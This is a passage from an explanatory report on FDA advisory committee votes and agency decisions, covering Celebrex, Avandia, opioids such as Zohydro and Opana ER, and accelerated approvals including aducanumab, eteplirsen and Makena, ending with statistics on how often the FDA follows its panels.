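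The FDA also disagreed with the panel about the science. Wood said the votes gave a "clear ranking" of the three drugs, with Celebrex the safest. Jenkins and Seligman thought the data could not support any ranking. In one trial, 400 mg of Celebrex a day, split into two doses, was associated with 2.5 times the placebo group's rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. In a nearly identical trial, the same amount taken once a day was associated with only 1.1 times the placebo rate. Large trials had also failed to show that COX-2 drugs were consistently worse for the heart than ibuprofen or diclofenac, an older painkiller. Jenkins and Seligman therefore recommended a boxed warning for every prescription drug in the wider family.

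Vioxx was already off the market, so the FDA had nothing to withdraw. To sell it again, Merck would have needed approval for a new label, and Jenkins and Seligman wanted another committee meeting before sales resumed.

Later evidence was more favorable to Celebrex. In the large PRECISION trial, 2.3% of patients on Celebrex had cardiovascular events, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. A later panel voted 15–5, with one abstention, to update the label, according to the Arthritis Foundation's *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Softening “Celebrex” Safety Labeling*. Critics of the trial pointed out that more than half the patients had stopped taking their assigned drug and that the doses were not equivalent. The trial supports the decision to keep Celebrex on the market, but provides little evidence about the high doses that had caused the alarm.

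In 2007 a committee voted 20–1 against Merck's next COX-2 drug, Arcoxia. Patient Care's *FDA Advisers Give Overwhelming Rejection to Etoricoxib (Arcoxia)* reported that an FDA official took the vote to mean the agency should not approve another drug with the same risks and no unique benefit. Bextra had no proven unique benefit either, yet it had won a majority two years earlier. The panels and the data differed, but members may also find it easier to refuse a new drug than to take away one that patients already use.

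### Three reviews of Avandia

Nissen also helped start the dispute over Avandia (rosiglitazone). The FDA had approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint. The approval trials had not shown whether it raised or lowered the risk of heart attacks, a common cause of death in people with diabetes.

In May 2007 Nissen and Kathy Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, a meta-analysis of 42 trials. They counted 86 heart attacks among patients taking Avandia and 72 in the comparison groups, and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 3% increase to a 98% increase.

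In the raw totals, however, heart attacks were slightly less common with Avandia, occurring in roughly 0.55% of the about 15,600 patients who took it and 0.59% of the about 12,300 who did not. These totals are misleading because some trials put far more patients on Avandia than in the comparison group. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results. Their estimate was still fragile because it relied on 158 heart attacks, mostly from short trials not designed to measure heart risk, and because they did not have individual patients' records.

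The FDA's own analysis of company data also pointed to a higher risk. On 30 July 2007 a joint panel of diabetes and drug safety experts voted 20–3 that Avandia increased the risk of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart. It then voted 22–1 to keep the drug on sale. Most members evidently thought the evidence justified a warning but not a withdrawal. The FDA added a boxed warning that November.

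By July 2010 the panel had new studies to consider, but they conflicted. Graham and colleagues had examined the records of some 227,000 older Americans and found more strokes, heart failure and deaths with Avandia than with Actos, a similar diabetes drug, but no clear difference in heart attacks. GlaxoSmithKline's RECORD trial, with 4,447 patients, showed no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, although heart failure was about twice as common with Avandia. An FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, questioned how the trial's staff had handled individual cases.

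This time the FDA offered the 33 members a range of actions. Twelve chose withdrawal, ten chose stronger warnings with restrictions on use, seven chose stronger warnings alone, three wanted no change and one abstained. Withdrawal got the most votes, but the result could be accurately summarized either as 20 members for keeping Avandia on sale or as 22 for withdrawing or restricting it. In September the FDA limited Avandia largely to existing users and patients whom other drugs could not help, while European regulators suspended it.

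The FDA also ordered an independent check of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University re-examined the cases and got results close to the original ones. In June 2013 a 26-member panel again voted on several options. Thirteen members chose to loosen the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions that November and ended the remaining safety programme in 2015.

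Duke's check answered many of the doubts about how the trial's staff had counted cases, but the trial was still too small to give a precise estimate. The estimate for heart attacks was a 13% increase, with a confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase. That range includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski estimated in 2007.

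## Zohydro and other opioid decisions

Vioxx and Avandia endangered the patients who took them, so a large enough trial could in principle measure the harm. Opioid painkillers also harm people who never enter a trial. When a doctor prescribes capsules for back pain, the person who overdoses may be a relative who found them or a stranger who bought them. Regulators call this movement of legal drugs to people without a prescription "diversion".

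Companies' trials measure pain relief in patients. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, cites research showing that approvals of opioids for chronic pain between 1997 and 2018 generally relied on a few trials of 12 weeks or less. Few of the applications systematically assessed risks such as diversion. Some opioid trials give everyone the drug first, then compare it with placebo only in people who tolerated it and felt better. This design makes a benefit easier to detect but tends to understate side effects.

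More than 107,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2021, and over 80,000 of those deaths involved legal or illicit opioids. But about one adult in five had chronic pain in 2019, and some of them need these drugs. A committee reviewing an opioid therefore has to decide whose harm to count as well as how large it is.

### Zohydro and the 2012 vote

In April 2012 the drug company Zogenix applied to sell Zohydro ER, a twice-daily hydrocodone capsule for chronic pain. Americans already used hydrocodone widely, but only in products that combined it with another drug, commonly acetaminophen (paracetamol). Most of these tablets contained 2.5 to 10 mg of hydrocodone. Zohydro capsules contained 10 to 50 mg, released over 12 hours, and no other drug. Leaving out acetaminophen spared patients on high doses the risk of liver damage, but it also made the drug more attractive to people who inject opioids.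 Zohydro also lacked an abuse-deterrent formulation, which makes a drug harder to crush, dissolve or inject.

BioCentury's *FDA reviewers* (2012) reported that the FDA's reviewers expected more abuse of Zohydro than of the combination products. They based this on oxycodone, a similar opioid already sold in both forms. In 2008 there were 24 emergency visits for every million combination tablets sold and 85 for every million extended-release tablets, according to The Hospitalist's *Panel votes against hydrocodone because of abuse potential*. Counting by the tablet exaggerates the difference, because patients take fewer extended-release tablets. If they took two a day instead of four to six combination tablets, the extended-release rate per day of treatment would be 1.2 to 1.8 times the combination rate, rather than about 3.5 times.

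The anesthetic and analgesic drugs committee met on 7 December 2012. No member needed a conflict-of-interest waiver, and GAO later counted only one waiver in 17 meetings of the opioid committees. The committee voted 8–5, with one abstention, that Zohydro was effective, but 9–5 that Zogenix had not shown it to be safe. It then voted 11–2, with one abstention, against approval, so at least five of the eight members who voted that the drug was effective, and at least two of the five who voted that it was safe, must have voted against approving it.

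The minutes seem to conflict with the vote on safety, because they record that the committee agreed Zogenix had met the FDA's standards for both safety and efficacy. FDA officials later quoted the chair as saying that the company had done what the agency asked, but that adding the drug would not serve public health without stronger controls or an abuse deterrent. Some members probably took "safe" to mean safe for a patient who follows the label, while others took it to mean safe to have on the market.

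James Ramsay, a critical care doctor on the panel, predicted that Zohydro would be "the choice drug for diversion and extraction". Members also thought the existing risk programme for long-acting opioids was too weak. It required companies to offer doctors training, but doctors did not have to take it. Zogenix had offered extra measures, including a locking bottle cap, but members wanted compulsory training and limits on distribution. Parents whose children had died after becoming addicted to painkillers asked the FDA to refuse approval.

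Much of this criticism applied to every long-acting opioid, as Pink Sheet (2012) noted. Bob Rappaport, who ran the FDA division responsible for the drug, accepted at the meeting that Zohydro would probably add to opioid abuse, according to a passage reproduced on the blog 1boringoldman. But he accused members of punishing Zogenix for "the sins of the previous developers", which he said the FDA could not legally do.

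### Why the FDA approved it

The FDA approved Zohydro on 25 October 2013, almost eight months after its target date. In its approval memorandum, the agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients whose doctors prescribed it "properly, thoughtfully and carefully". The committee had worried mostly about the risks to people other than these patients.

To limit misuse, the agency restricted the drug to people whose pain was severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock treatment and for whom alternatives were inadequate. It also required a boxed warning and further studies of misuse, addiction and overdose. These measures relied heavily on careful prescribing, and the committee doubted that the existing programme could ensure it.

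The FDA (2014) said in a fact sheet that Zohydro's risk of abuse was similar to that of other long-acting opioids and that it would mostly take sales from drugs already available. This is consistent with the reviewers' forecast, because they had compared Zohydro with weaker combination tablets. The effect on public health would depend on what patients had been taking before, since switching from another long-acting opioid might add little to the total risk, but switching from a combination tablet could add more. The FDA expected both kinds of switch but did not estimate in the fact sheet how many patients would make each.

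Critics asked why the FDA had not required an abuse deterrent. The agency's policy was to decide this "product-by-product" (Stubbs, 2013, *FDA Makes Zohydro ER the First Approved Single-Entity Hydrocodone Analgesic*). The technology was new, and it did not stop people from swallowing too many intact capsules. A year later, three FDA officials argued that no deterrent on the market had been shown to reduce addiction or death (*FDA Officials*, 2014).

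Later evidence partly supported the FDA. In September 2020 two committees reviewed studies of a crush-resistant version of OxyContin sold since 2010. They voted 20–7 that it had reduced snorting, injecting and other non-oral misuse. But they found, by 26–2 and 26–1, that the evidence did not show that it had reduced overall misuse of OxyContin or the risk of overdose. Members also thought that some users had probably switched to heroin or other opioids, though a study by FDA researchers had found no evidence that the new version increased heroin use. The deterrent that the 2012 panel wanted might therefore have changed how people abused Zohydro without preventing many deaths. The panel's other main demand was compulsory training for prescribers, which Congress introduced for controlled drugs in December 2022.

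The FDA's defenders also argued that it should treat all opioids alike. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, and two colleagues called for tighter prescribing of all opioids instead of restrictions on one, according to BioCentury's *FDA calls for new opioids standard*. The law does not generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones, and Zogenix could fairly have complained if the FDA had refused its drug over a risk that competitors' products shared. But past approvals then set the standard for new ones, so if the FDA underestimated the danger of the first long-acting opioids, later applicants benefit from the mistake. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Proto (2015) that Zohydro did not meet "a compelling clinical need", but the FDA had no general power to demand one.

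### The reaction, and the end of Zohydro

Within hours of the approval, Congressman William Keating called it "outrageous". The attorneys general of 28 states and Guam asked the FDA to reconsider or to set a timetable for adding an abuse deterrent, and members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to force the drug off the market. By 11 March 2014 two legislators had asked the health secretary to overturn the decision. Gaffney (2014), in *Pressure Mounts on DHHS to Overturn FDA Decision on Zohydro*, noted that a secretary had done this only once in the agency's history.

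Massachusetts banned doctors from prescribing Zohydro until the state was satisfied with the safeguards. Zogenix (2014) argued in its federal complaint that the state was trying to override the FDA's decision not to require a deterrent. The court blocked the ban in April 2014, ruling that federal law took precedence.

In 2016 the FDA promised to consult advisory committees about most new opioids before approval, and Congress then wrote a broader version of the promise into law. According to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer’s Troxyca And The Limits Of Advisory Committee Review For Opioids*, the first new opioid the FDA approved under the policy carried a label its committee had not supported.

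Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told senators that the agency should have taken Zohydro back to the committee before approving it, as Pink Sheet's *FDA's Opioid Regret?* reported. He thought the FDA had dealt with the panel's concerns about post-approval controls but should have shown this in public. A second meeting could have tested that claim and would have let members say whether the new label and studies changed their minds.

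Zogenix introduced a version of Zohydro in 2015 that turned into a gel when crushed and dissolved, but the FDA never allowed the company to market it as abuse-deterrent. A later owner stopped selling the drug, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2022 at the owner's request. The withdrawal was not for safety reasons, so it does not show that the committee was right about the danger.

### OxyContin, Opana ER and Dsuvia

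The FDA had approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's extended-release oxycodone, on 12 December 1995. Brillient Corporation mentions no committee meeting in its history of the approval, so an advisory committee probably did not vote on it. The agency expected the slow release to discourage abuse because users would not get an immediate high. But users could get one by crushing the tablets, and the label's warning against crushing them may have shown some people how.

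Purdue marketed OxyContin aggressively and played down the risk of addiction. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000, and the number of people who said they had used it non-medically grew from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003. A committee might have questioned the theory about slow release in 1995, but it would have had no data from OxyContin's use on the market to test the theory.

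The committees that reviewed Opana ER in March 2017 had such a record. The drug was an extended-release version of the opioid oxymorphone, and its manufacturer, Endo, had reformulated it to make the tablets harder to crush. Some people who had snorted the old tablets began injecting the new ones. They injected often because the effect wore off quickly. The tablets were also expensive and needed a lot of liquid to dissolve. This encouraged people to share equipment, and outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C followed.

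The committees voted 18–8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. Members in the minority pointed out that Opana ER was still a useful painkiller for patients who took it as prescribed, much as the FDA had argued about Zohydro. This time the agency sided with the majority. In June 2017 it asked Endo to stop selling the drug, the first time it had made such a request about an opioid because of the consequences of abuse. Unlike the Zohydro panel, which had only a forecast, the committees had evidence of actual infections. But waiting for that evidence meant that people were infected first. The FDA had noted signs of a shift towards injection in 2013, and health officials had linked the drug to an HIV outbreak by 2015.

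The dispute over Dsuvia was about who had attended the committee meeting. Dsuvia is a tablet that dissolves under the tongue and contains sufentanil, a powerful opioid. AcelRx developed it with the Defense Department, which wanted a painkiller for battlefields where an intravenous line might be impractical. In October 2018 the committee voted 10–3 for approval, and the FDA approved the drug the next month for use only in certified, medically supervised settings.

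The committee's chair had missed the meeting because of a scheduling conflict. He signed a letter from the advocacy group Public Citizen that criticised the FDA for not inviting the full drug safety committee and warned that medical staff might divert the drug. Two critics claimed in a newspaper article that the agency had disinvited all but three of the safety committee's members. If that committee's 11 core seats were full, eight of its members were missing along with the chair, and practically all nine would have had to vote no to produce a majority against Dsuvia. Their absence probably did not decide the vote, though they might have persuaded some of the ten who supported the drug.

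Brillient Corporation's reviewers chose these cases partly because they were controversial, so they cannot show how often the FDA approves opioids against its committees' advice. The review also covers Hydexor, which combines an opioid with an anti-nausea drug. Committees voted against it 19–2 in 2018 and 14–7 in 2020, and the FDA had not approved it by the time of the review.

### Counting harm to people who are not patients

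In 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies how it should regulate opioids during the overdose crisis. Their 2017 report advised the agency, in every opioid decision, to consider effects on public health, including diversion and the possibility that restrictions would push people towards heroin. It also proposed a review of all approved opioids, modelled on the Drug Efficacy Study of the 1960s.

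The FDA adopted part of this advice. In 2018 it asked the Dsuvia committee directly about misuse and accidental exposure, but did not ask whether the drug was better than existing opioids. That year Congress confirmed that the agency could weigh misuse when deciding whether to approve a controlled drug. In draft guidance in June 2019, the FDA listed risks to children and other members of a patient's household among the factors it would consider.

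Measuring those risks before a drug goes on sale is harder, because much of the evidence appears only once people are using the product. The draft gave companies few details on how to do it. The FDA also commissioned a computer model of how people move between misuse, addiction, treatment and overdose. It can compare policies, but it left out counterfeit pills and non-opioid drugs, even though more than 60% of opioid-related deaths in 2018 also involved a non-opioid drug.

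By January 2023 the guidance was still a draft, and the FDA did not appear to have carried out the proposed review of all approved opioids. The FDA also said it had no authority to require a new opioid to be safer than those already on sale. Bills in both houses of Congress would have let the agency refuse an opioid that offered no significant advantage. Brillient Corporation saw a case for this power but warned against applying it only to new drugs, because older and more dangerous opioids could then stay on the market.

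## Approvals based on surrogate endpoints

The dispute over Zohydro was mostly about harm, because patients who take an opioid can tell within hours whether their pain has eased. In Alzheimer's disease and many cancers, a drug's benefit may take years to measure. A company can instead seek accelerated approval if the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as the amount of a protein in the brain, is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit for patients. Neither federal law nor the FDA defines how likely that has to be, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department. A panel and the agency can therefore agree about a drug's effect on the surrogate and still disagree about whether to approve it.

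### How a drug can improve a scan but not a patient

Researchers often start looking for a surrogate when they notice that patients with more of some substance do worse. If the substance causes the damage, removing it should help. But it may be a by-product of the disease, or an earlier cause may produce both the substance and the symptoms. In either case, a drug could remove all of the substance without affecting the disease.

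Even a substance that causes damage can be a poor surrogate. Reducing it may not help patients if other processes do more harm or if the cells have already died. The drug may also cause harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. Avandia, for example, lowered blood sugar, but its approval trials could not show its effects on the heart.

For a surrogate to be valid, the drug must affect patients' outcomes through its effect on the surrogate, as *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains. Correlation with the outcome is not enough. LDL cholesterol meets this standard for heart disease, and the FDA accepts it for ordinary approval. Companies testing drugs for several rare diseases measure how far patients can walk in six minutes, but studies have not established that this distance explains how the patients fare later. The FDA can accept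 an unvalidated surrogate like this only for accelerated approval.

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which it sold as Aduhelm, shows the difficulty in numbers. The drug is an antibody that clears plaques of a protein called beta-amyloid from the brain. Biogen ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and measured patients' decline on an 18-point dementia scale. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of aducanumab and lecanemab, gives the results for the high dose after 78 weeks:

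- In EMERGE, patients on the drug declined by 0.39 points less than patients on placebo, or 22% less. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.69 points less.
- In ENGAGE, they declined by 0.03 points more. The interval ran from 0.26 points less to 0.33 points more.

Scans showed less plaque in both trials. Someone who saw only the scans would have expected patients to benefit in both, but they benefited in only one. An average of the two results, weighted by precision, gives a benefit of roughly 0.18 points, with an interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03. The estimate is rough because Biogen stopped both trials early, but it is consistent with a small benefit or none.

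Supporters of the drug thought that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. Those who completed 14 months on the full dose declined 27% more slowly. However, people who stay on a drug for 14 months may differ from those who do not, so this comparison is no longer randomized. Sceptics suspected that EMERGE's result came from a placebo group that did unusually badly. As a side effect, about 35% of high-dose patients in each trial developed swelling or small bleeds visible on brain scans, and about 7% stopped treatment because of them.

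### A briefing document written with the company

Biogen had stopped both trials in March 2019, after independent monitors concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. At a conference two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. In June the company and the agency agreed to analyse the results together. Over the next year their staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees.

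The FDA often works closely with companies on diseases that lack good treatments, and its internal review found these contacts appropriate, though more extensive than normal. But the agency had no complete record of them. It had also committed to the joint work before anyone had analyzed whether the data supported approval.

The FDA's statisticians had doubts early on. In September 2019 their reviewer told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the legal standard. Around October, after the statisticians had raised concerns, the working group stopped inviting them to its meetings.

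For aducanumab, Biogen and the FDA wrote a single briefing document together instead of the usual two. The FDA's cancer office had done this nine times, but only when its own reviewers broadly agreed. The FDA's statisticians did not see a draft of the aducanumab document until two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after writing began. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees also found that the FDA had asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by FDA staff into the company's section. Advisory committee members could not always tell whose view they were reading, and Biogen knew in advance how the agency would respond to its arguments.

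The FDA's internal review later concluded that a joint document was the wrong choice when its own offices disagreed so much. Citeline's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* reports that committee members had already complained about the document at the meeting, saying the agency had weighted the findings in Biogen's favour and played down the conflict between the trials.

### The four votes of November 2020

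The panel heard dissent from Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, who wanted another trial. He told members that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", as RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reported.

The 11 members voted on four questions and could answer yes, no or "uncertain". The questions here are shortened from the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The first two vote counts come from BioSpace (2020), and the others from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

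| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, another trial of the drug, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

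The panel rejected the application even though the briefing document favoured it, partly because the conflict between the trials was easy to see. A slanted document might have been more persuasive if the weakness had been hidden in the statistical methods.

The FDA did not ask the panel whether clearing plaque would probably help patients. The third question came closest, but it was about the drug's effect on the biology of the disease, which can change without patients getting better. Dunn told the panel that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Only five members said yes even to the weaker claim about biology, so it seems unlikely that a majority would have accepted amyloid as a surrogate, though the discussion might have gone differently if the FDA had asked them to consider it.

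### The switch to accelerated approval

The FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval until 7 April 2021, when an internal council of experts gave an unfavourable opinion. Officials then turned to accelerated approval. They discussed it with Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre, on 26 April, told Biogen two days later that they were considering it, and approved the drug on 7 June. Neither the outside advisory committee nor the internal council had considered accelerated approval.

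Cavazzoni and the heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres supported the decision to approve Aduhelm, while the head of biostatistics argued that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval. Peter Stein, who ran the office responsible for new drugs, accepted that the evidence did not meet the standard for ordinary approval, but he thought the results "strongly suggest" that patients might benefit (quoted in Advisory Board, 2021). He also disputed Massie's explanation that the placebo group had done unusually badly, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*.

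On the day of the approval, Dunn sent the panel's chair a memorandum, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He acknowledged that the panel had not directly discussed accelerated approval, because the meeting had concentrated on clinical benefit. He wrote that the reduction in plaque was well proven and reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

The FDA later told congressional investigators that it had relied on data from three similar drugs, including Biogen and Eisai's lecanemab and Eli Lilly's donanemab, and that some of the data were not available when the panel met. Lilly first announced its trial results in January 2021, so the agency knew more by the spring than the panel had known in November. This new evidence on the central question was a good reason to call the panel back. The FDA's 2018 guidance for Alzheimer's trials still stated that there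 was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit.

Three panel members resigned within weeks of aducanumab's approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Some who resigned thought the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*.

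### How aducanumab left the market

The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. FDA staff had proposed this wording. Biogen's team worried about the lack of evidence in sicker patients, but the company accepted the label. A month after approval, once doctors had objected, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow it.

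Biogen had forecast peak sales of up to $18 billion a year and set the price at $56,000 per patient. But several large medical centres and insurers refused to offer or cover the drug, and Biogen halved the price. Sales in 2021 totalled $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month, after the European regulator had recommended rejection, according to Pink Sheet's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility*. Hospitals and insurers had in effect reviewed the drug again and reached the same conclusion as the panel, although price must have strongly influenced their decisions.

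The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. In January 2024 the company gave up the drug and ended the trial, moving its resources to lecanemab and new treatments (Biogen, 2024). It is therefore unlikely that anyone will find out whether aducanumab works.

Lecanemab gives the best indirect evidence. It also clears amyloid, and in its main trial patients declined 0.45 points (about 27%) less over 18 months than the placebo group. Cavazzoni cited its approval in defence of the earlier decision and argued that the work on aducanumab had improved the FDA's understanding of amyloid as a surrogate (reported in Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm*). Lecanemab's success makes the FDA's premise more plausible, but antibodies differ in their targets and side effects, and the ENGAGE result still needs an explanation.

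### Eteplirsen, selinexor and Makena

Eteplirsen, from Sarepta Therapeutics, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease deramiocel was also developed to treat. The surrogate was dystrophin, a muscle protein that boys with the disease lack. The advisory committee voted against approval in 2016. FDA scientists also objected that there was too little evidence the drug worked, but the agency's leaders overruled them and granted accelerated approval that September. One panel member later complained that the leaders had also considered the company's finances, which the panel had not discussed.

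HHS OIG found that the FDA had considered analyses outside Sarepta's original plan, as it had for aducanumab. In January 2025, more than eight years after approval, the confirmatory trial was still unfinished, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*.

The FDA had a somewhat better reason to depart from its panel over selinexor, Karyopharm's drug for multiple myeloma. In 2019 the cancer committee voted 8–5 to wait for the results of a phase III trial, the large final stage of testing, but the FDA approved the drug that July without them. MedCity News reported that the trial's independent monitors had given the agency confidential early data. So the agency may have been right to differ from the panel, but outsiders could not check its reasoning. Critics pointed to the drug's toxicity. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*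 (Brennan, 2019) cites Vinay Prasad, a cancer specialist, who noted a fatal adverse event rate of 8.9% in the earlier trial. Many of these patients had already tried several treatments and had few left.

Makena, a hormone treatment meant to reduce the risk of premature birth, is the one case here with a clear result. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011 on the understanding that a confirmatory trial would settle the matter. The trial failed, but that did not automatically take the drug off the market. The agency brought it back to a committee in 2019 and again in 2022 before withdrawing the approval, so pregnant women could still receive it for at least three years after the first of those meetings.

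| Drug | Committee's advice | FDA's decision | Confirmatory trial | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | 10 against treating EMERGE as primary evidence, 1 uncertain (2020) | Accelerated approval, June 2021 | Biogen ended it early | Off the market |
| Eteplirsen | Against approval (2016) | Accelerated approval, September 2016 | Delayed and unfinished in January 2025 | Still on sale in January 2025 |
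| Selinexor | 8–5 to wait for phase III results (2019) | Accelerated approval, July 2019 | Phase III trial running at the time of approval | On sale from July 2019 |
| Makena | Reviewed again in 2019 and 2022, after the trial failed | Accelerated approval, 2011 | Failed | Approval withdrawn |

Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, caused a similar dispute. The FDA's leaders gave it accelerated approval in 2023, and critics accused them of ignoring their own scientists. Several children later died following treatment, which made it harder to dismiss doubts about the evidence as excessive caution.

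### The case for approving early

The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS crisis, when trials could not show whether a drug worked until enough patients had died. The pathway brought antiretroviral drugs to patients sooner. It later sped the approval of imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia, and of the cancer drug Keytruda, which Merck says reached patients about three years earlier than it otherwise would have.

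The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the drug works, *B* the benefit to a patient during the years of waiting if it does, and *H* the harm from side effects. Early approval helps patients on average if

*p* × *B* > *H*

Suppose a drug would give dying patients six more months if it worked, and its side effects would be as bad for them as losing one good month. Approval is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in six. A panel that insisted on near certainty would turn down many drugs that these patients would be right to take.

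Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study estimating that cancer patients had gained 263,000 years of life from early access by 2022. That averages about three and a half months for each of the 911,000 patients treated, though some probably gained years and others nothing. Between 1992 and 2021, half of all accelerated approvals became full approvals, typically after about three years.

The inequality does not account for how approval affects later evidence. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and the company is already earning money from the drug. If the trial never finishes, doctors may go on prescribing a useless drug for years. For this reason, eteplirsen's long delay matters more than the original vote. The argument also fits aducanumab less well than it fit the AIDS drugs, because Alzheimer's kills slowly and the best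 estimate of the drug's benefit was a fraction of a point on the scale.

### How the 2022 law changed confirmatory trials

By 2022, 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those drugs had trials past their original completion dates. Four had trials more than five years late. According to HHS OIG, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021.

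The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. Recruiting patients is easier at that stage because they cannot yet get the drug outside the trial. Companies must report on their trials' progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug, and it set up an internal council to keep the agency's use of accelerated approval consistent.

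Under later FDA guidance, for a trial to be "under way", enrolment must have started, the trial must be making progress, and its planned completion date must be consistent with "diligent and timely" work. For cancer drugs, the agency now prefers randomised trials, and a company can use the same trial first for accelerated approval and then for full approval. The label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

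These changes address delays after approval more than the approval decision itself. They would have made it harder for a company to put off its trial, as happened with eteplirsen, and easier to remove Makena. However, a small company may have to pay for a large trial before it has anything to sell. The reforms that Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe also do not require the FDA to ask an outside panel whether a surrogate is good enough, which it failed to do with aducanumab.

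In January 2025, HHS OIG recommended a more modest check, asking the FDA to define when the new internal council must advise on an application. The FDA did not agree, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without action, according to HHS OIG. The FDA did act on a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

### Were the panels better judges than the agency?

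Members of the aducanumab panel thought the trials had not shown a benefit. The FDA came to the same view, and Stein agreed that the evidence fell short of the ordinary standard. The agency then approved the drug on a different question, which it had not put to the panel. The case strongly suggests that the process was bad, but it does little to show whether the panel or the FDA had better judgement.

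The other cases are not much more help in judging whether the advisers or the agency reasoned better. Eteplirsen had no confirmatory result by January 2025. The panel and the agency had seen different data on selinexor, so a later success or failure would not show which had reasoned better. Makena's trial did fail, but the advisers who met in 2019 and 2022 did so after that failure, with much better evidence than the officials had when they approved the drug in 2011.

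A failed trial does not prove that the approval was a mistake. If the FDA approved ten drugs that each had a 70% chance of working, it should expect three to fail. An agency with no failures would probably be rejecting drugs it should approve. Four cases are also too few to separate skill from luck. Even if later trials had supported the panels in three of them, coin tosses would do at least as well 31% of the time.

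Journalists and investigators pay most attention when the FDA approves a drug against its advisers' recommendation, which is how these cases became famous. But Brennan reported that the agency is more often stricter than its panels. HHS OIG found serious concerns in 3 of the 24 accelerated approvals it examined. It had chosen 14 of them at random and the other 10 because people it interviewed had already raised concerns about them, so the rate across all accelerated approvals is probably lower than one in eight.

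Panel members seem to care more about hearing why the FDA rejected their advice than about winning every dispute. In a survey of more than 400 of them, 94% thought the FDA should have a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee's advice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. Dunn's memorandum explained the aducanumab decision, but only after the FDA had approved the drug, when the panel could no longer reply to his argument about amyloid.

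## How often the FDA follows its committees

The FDA approved Zohydro and aducanumab against its advisers' votes, and both decisions drew attention partly because such overrides are unusual. Researchers who compared votes with decisions over several years mostly found that they matched in about 80 to 90% of cases. The rate of agreement differs greatly between positive and negative votes, and it cannot show whether a vote changed the agency's decision.

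### Counts of votes and decisions

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers all 376 committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 that ended in a vote, on devices as well as drugs. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of these, about 62 cases, the committee had been favourable and the FDA was more restrictive. In the other 21 or so, the FDA was less restrictive than the committee.

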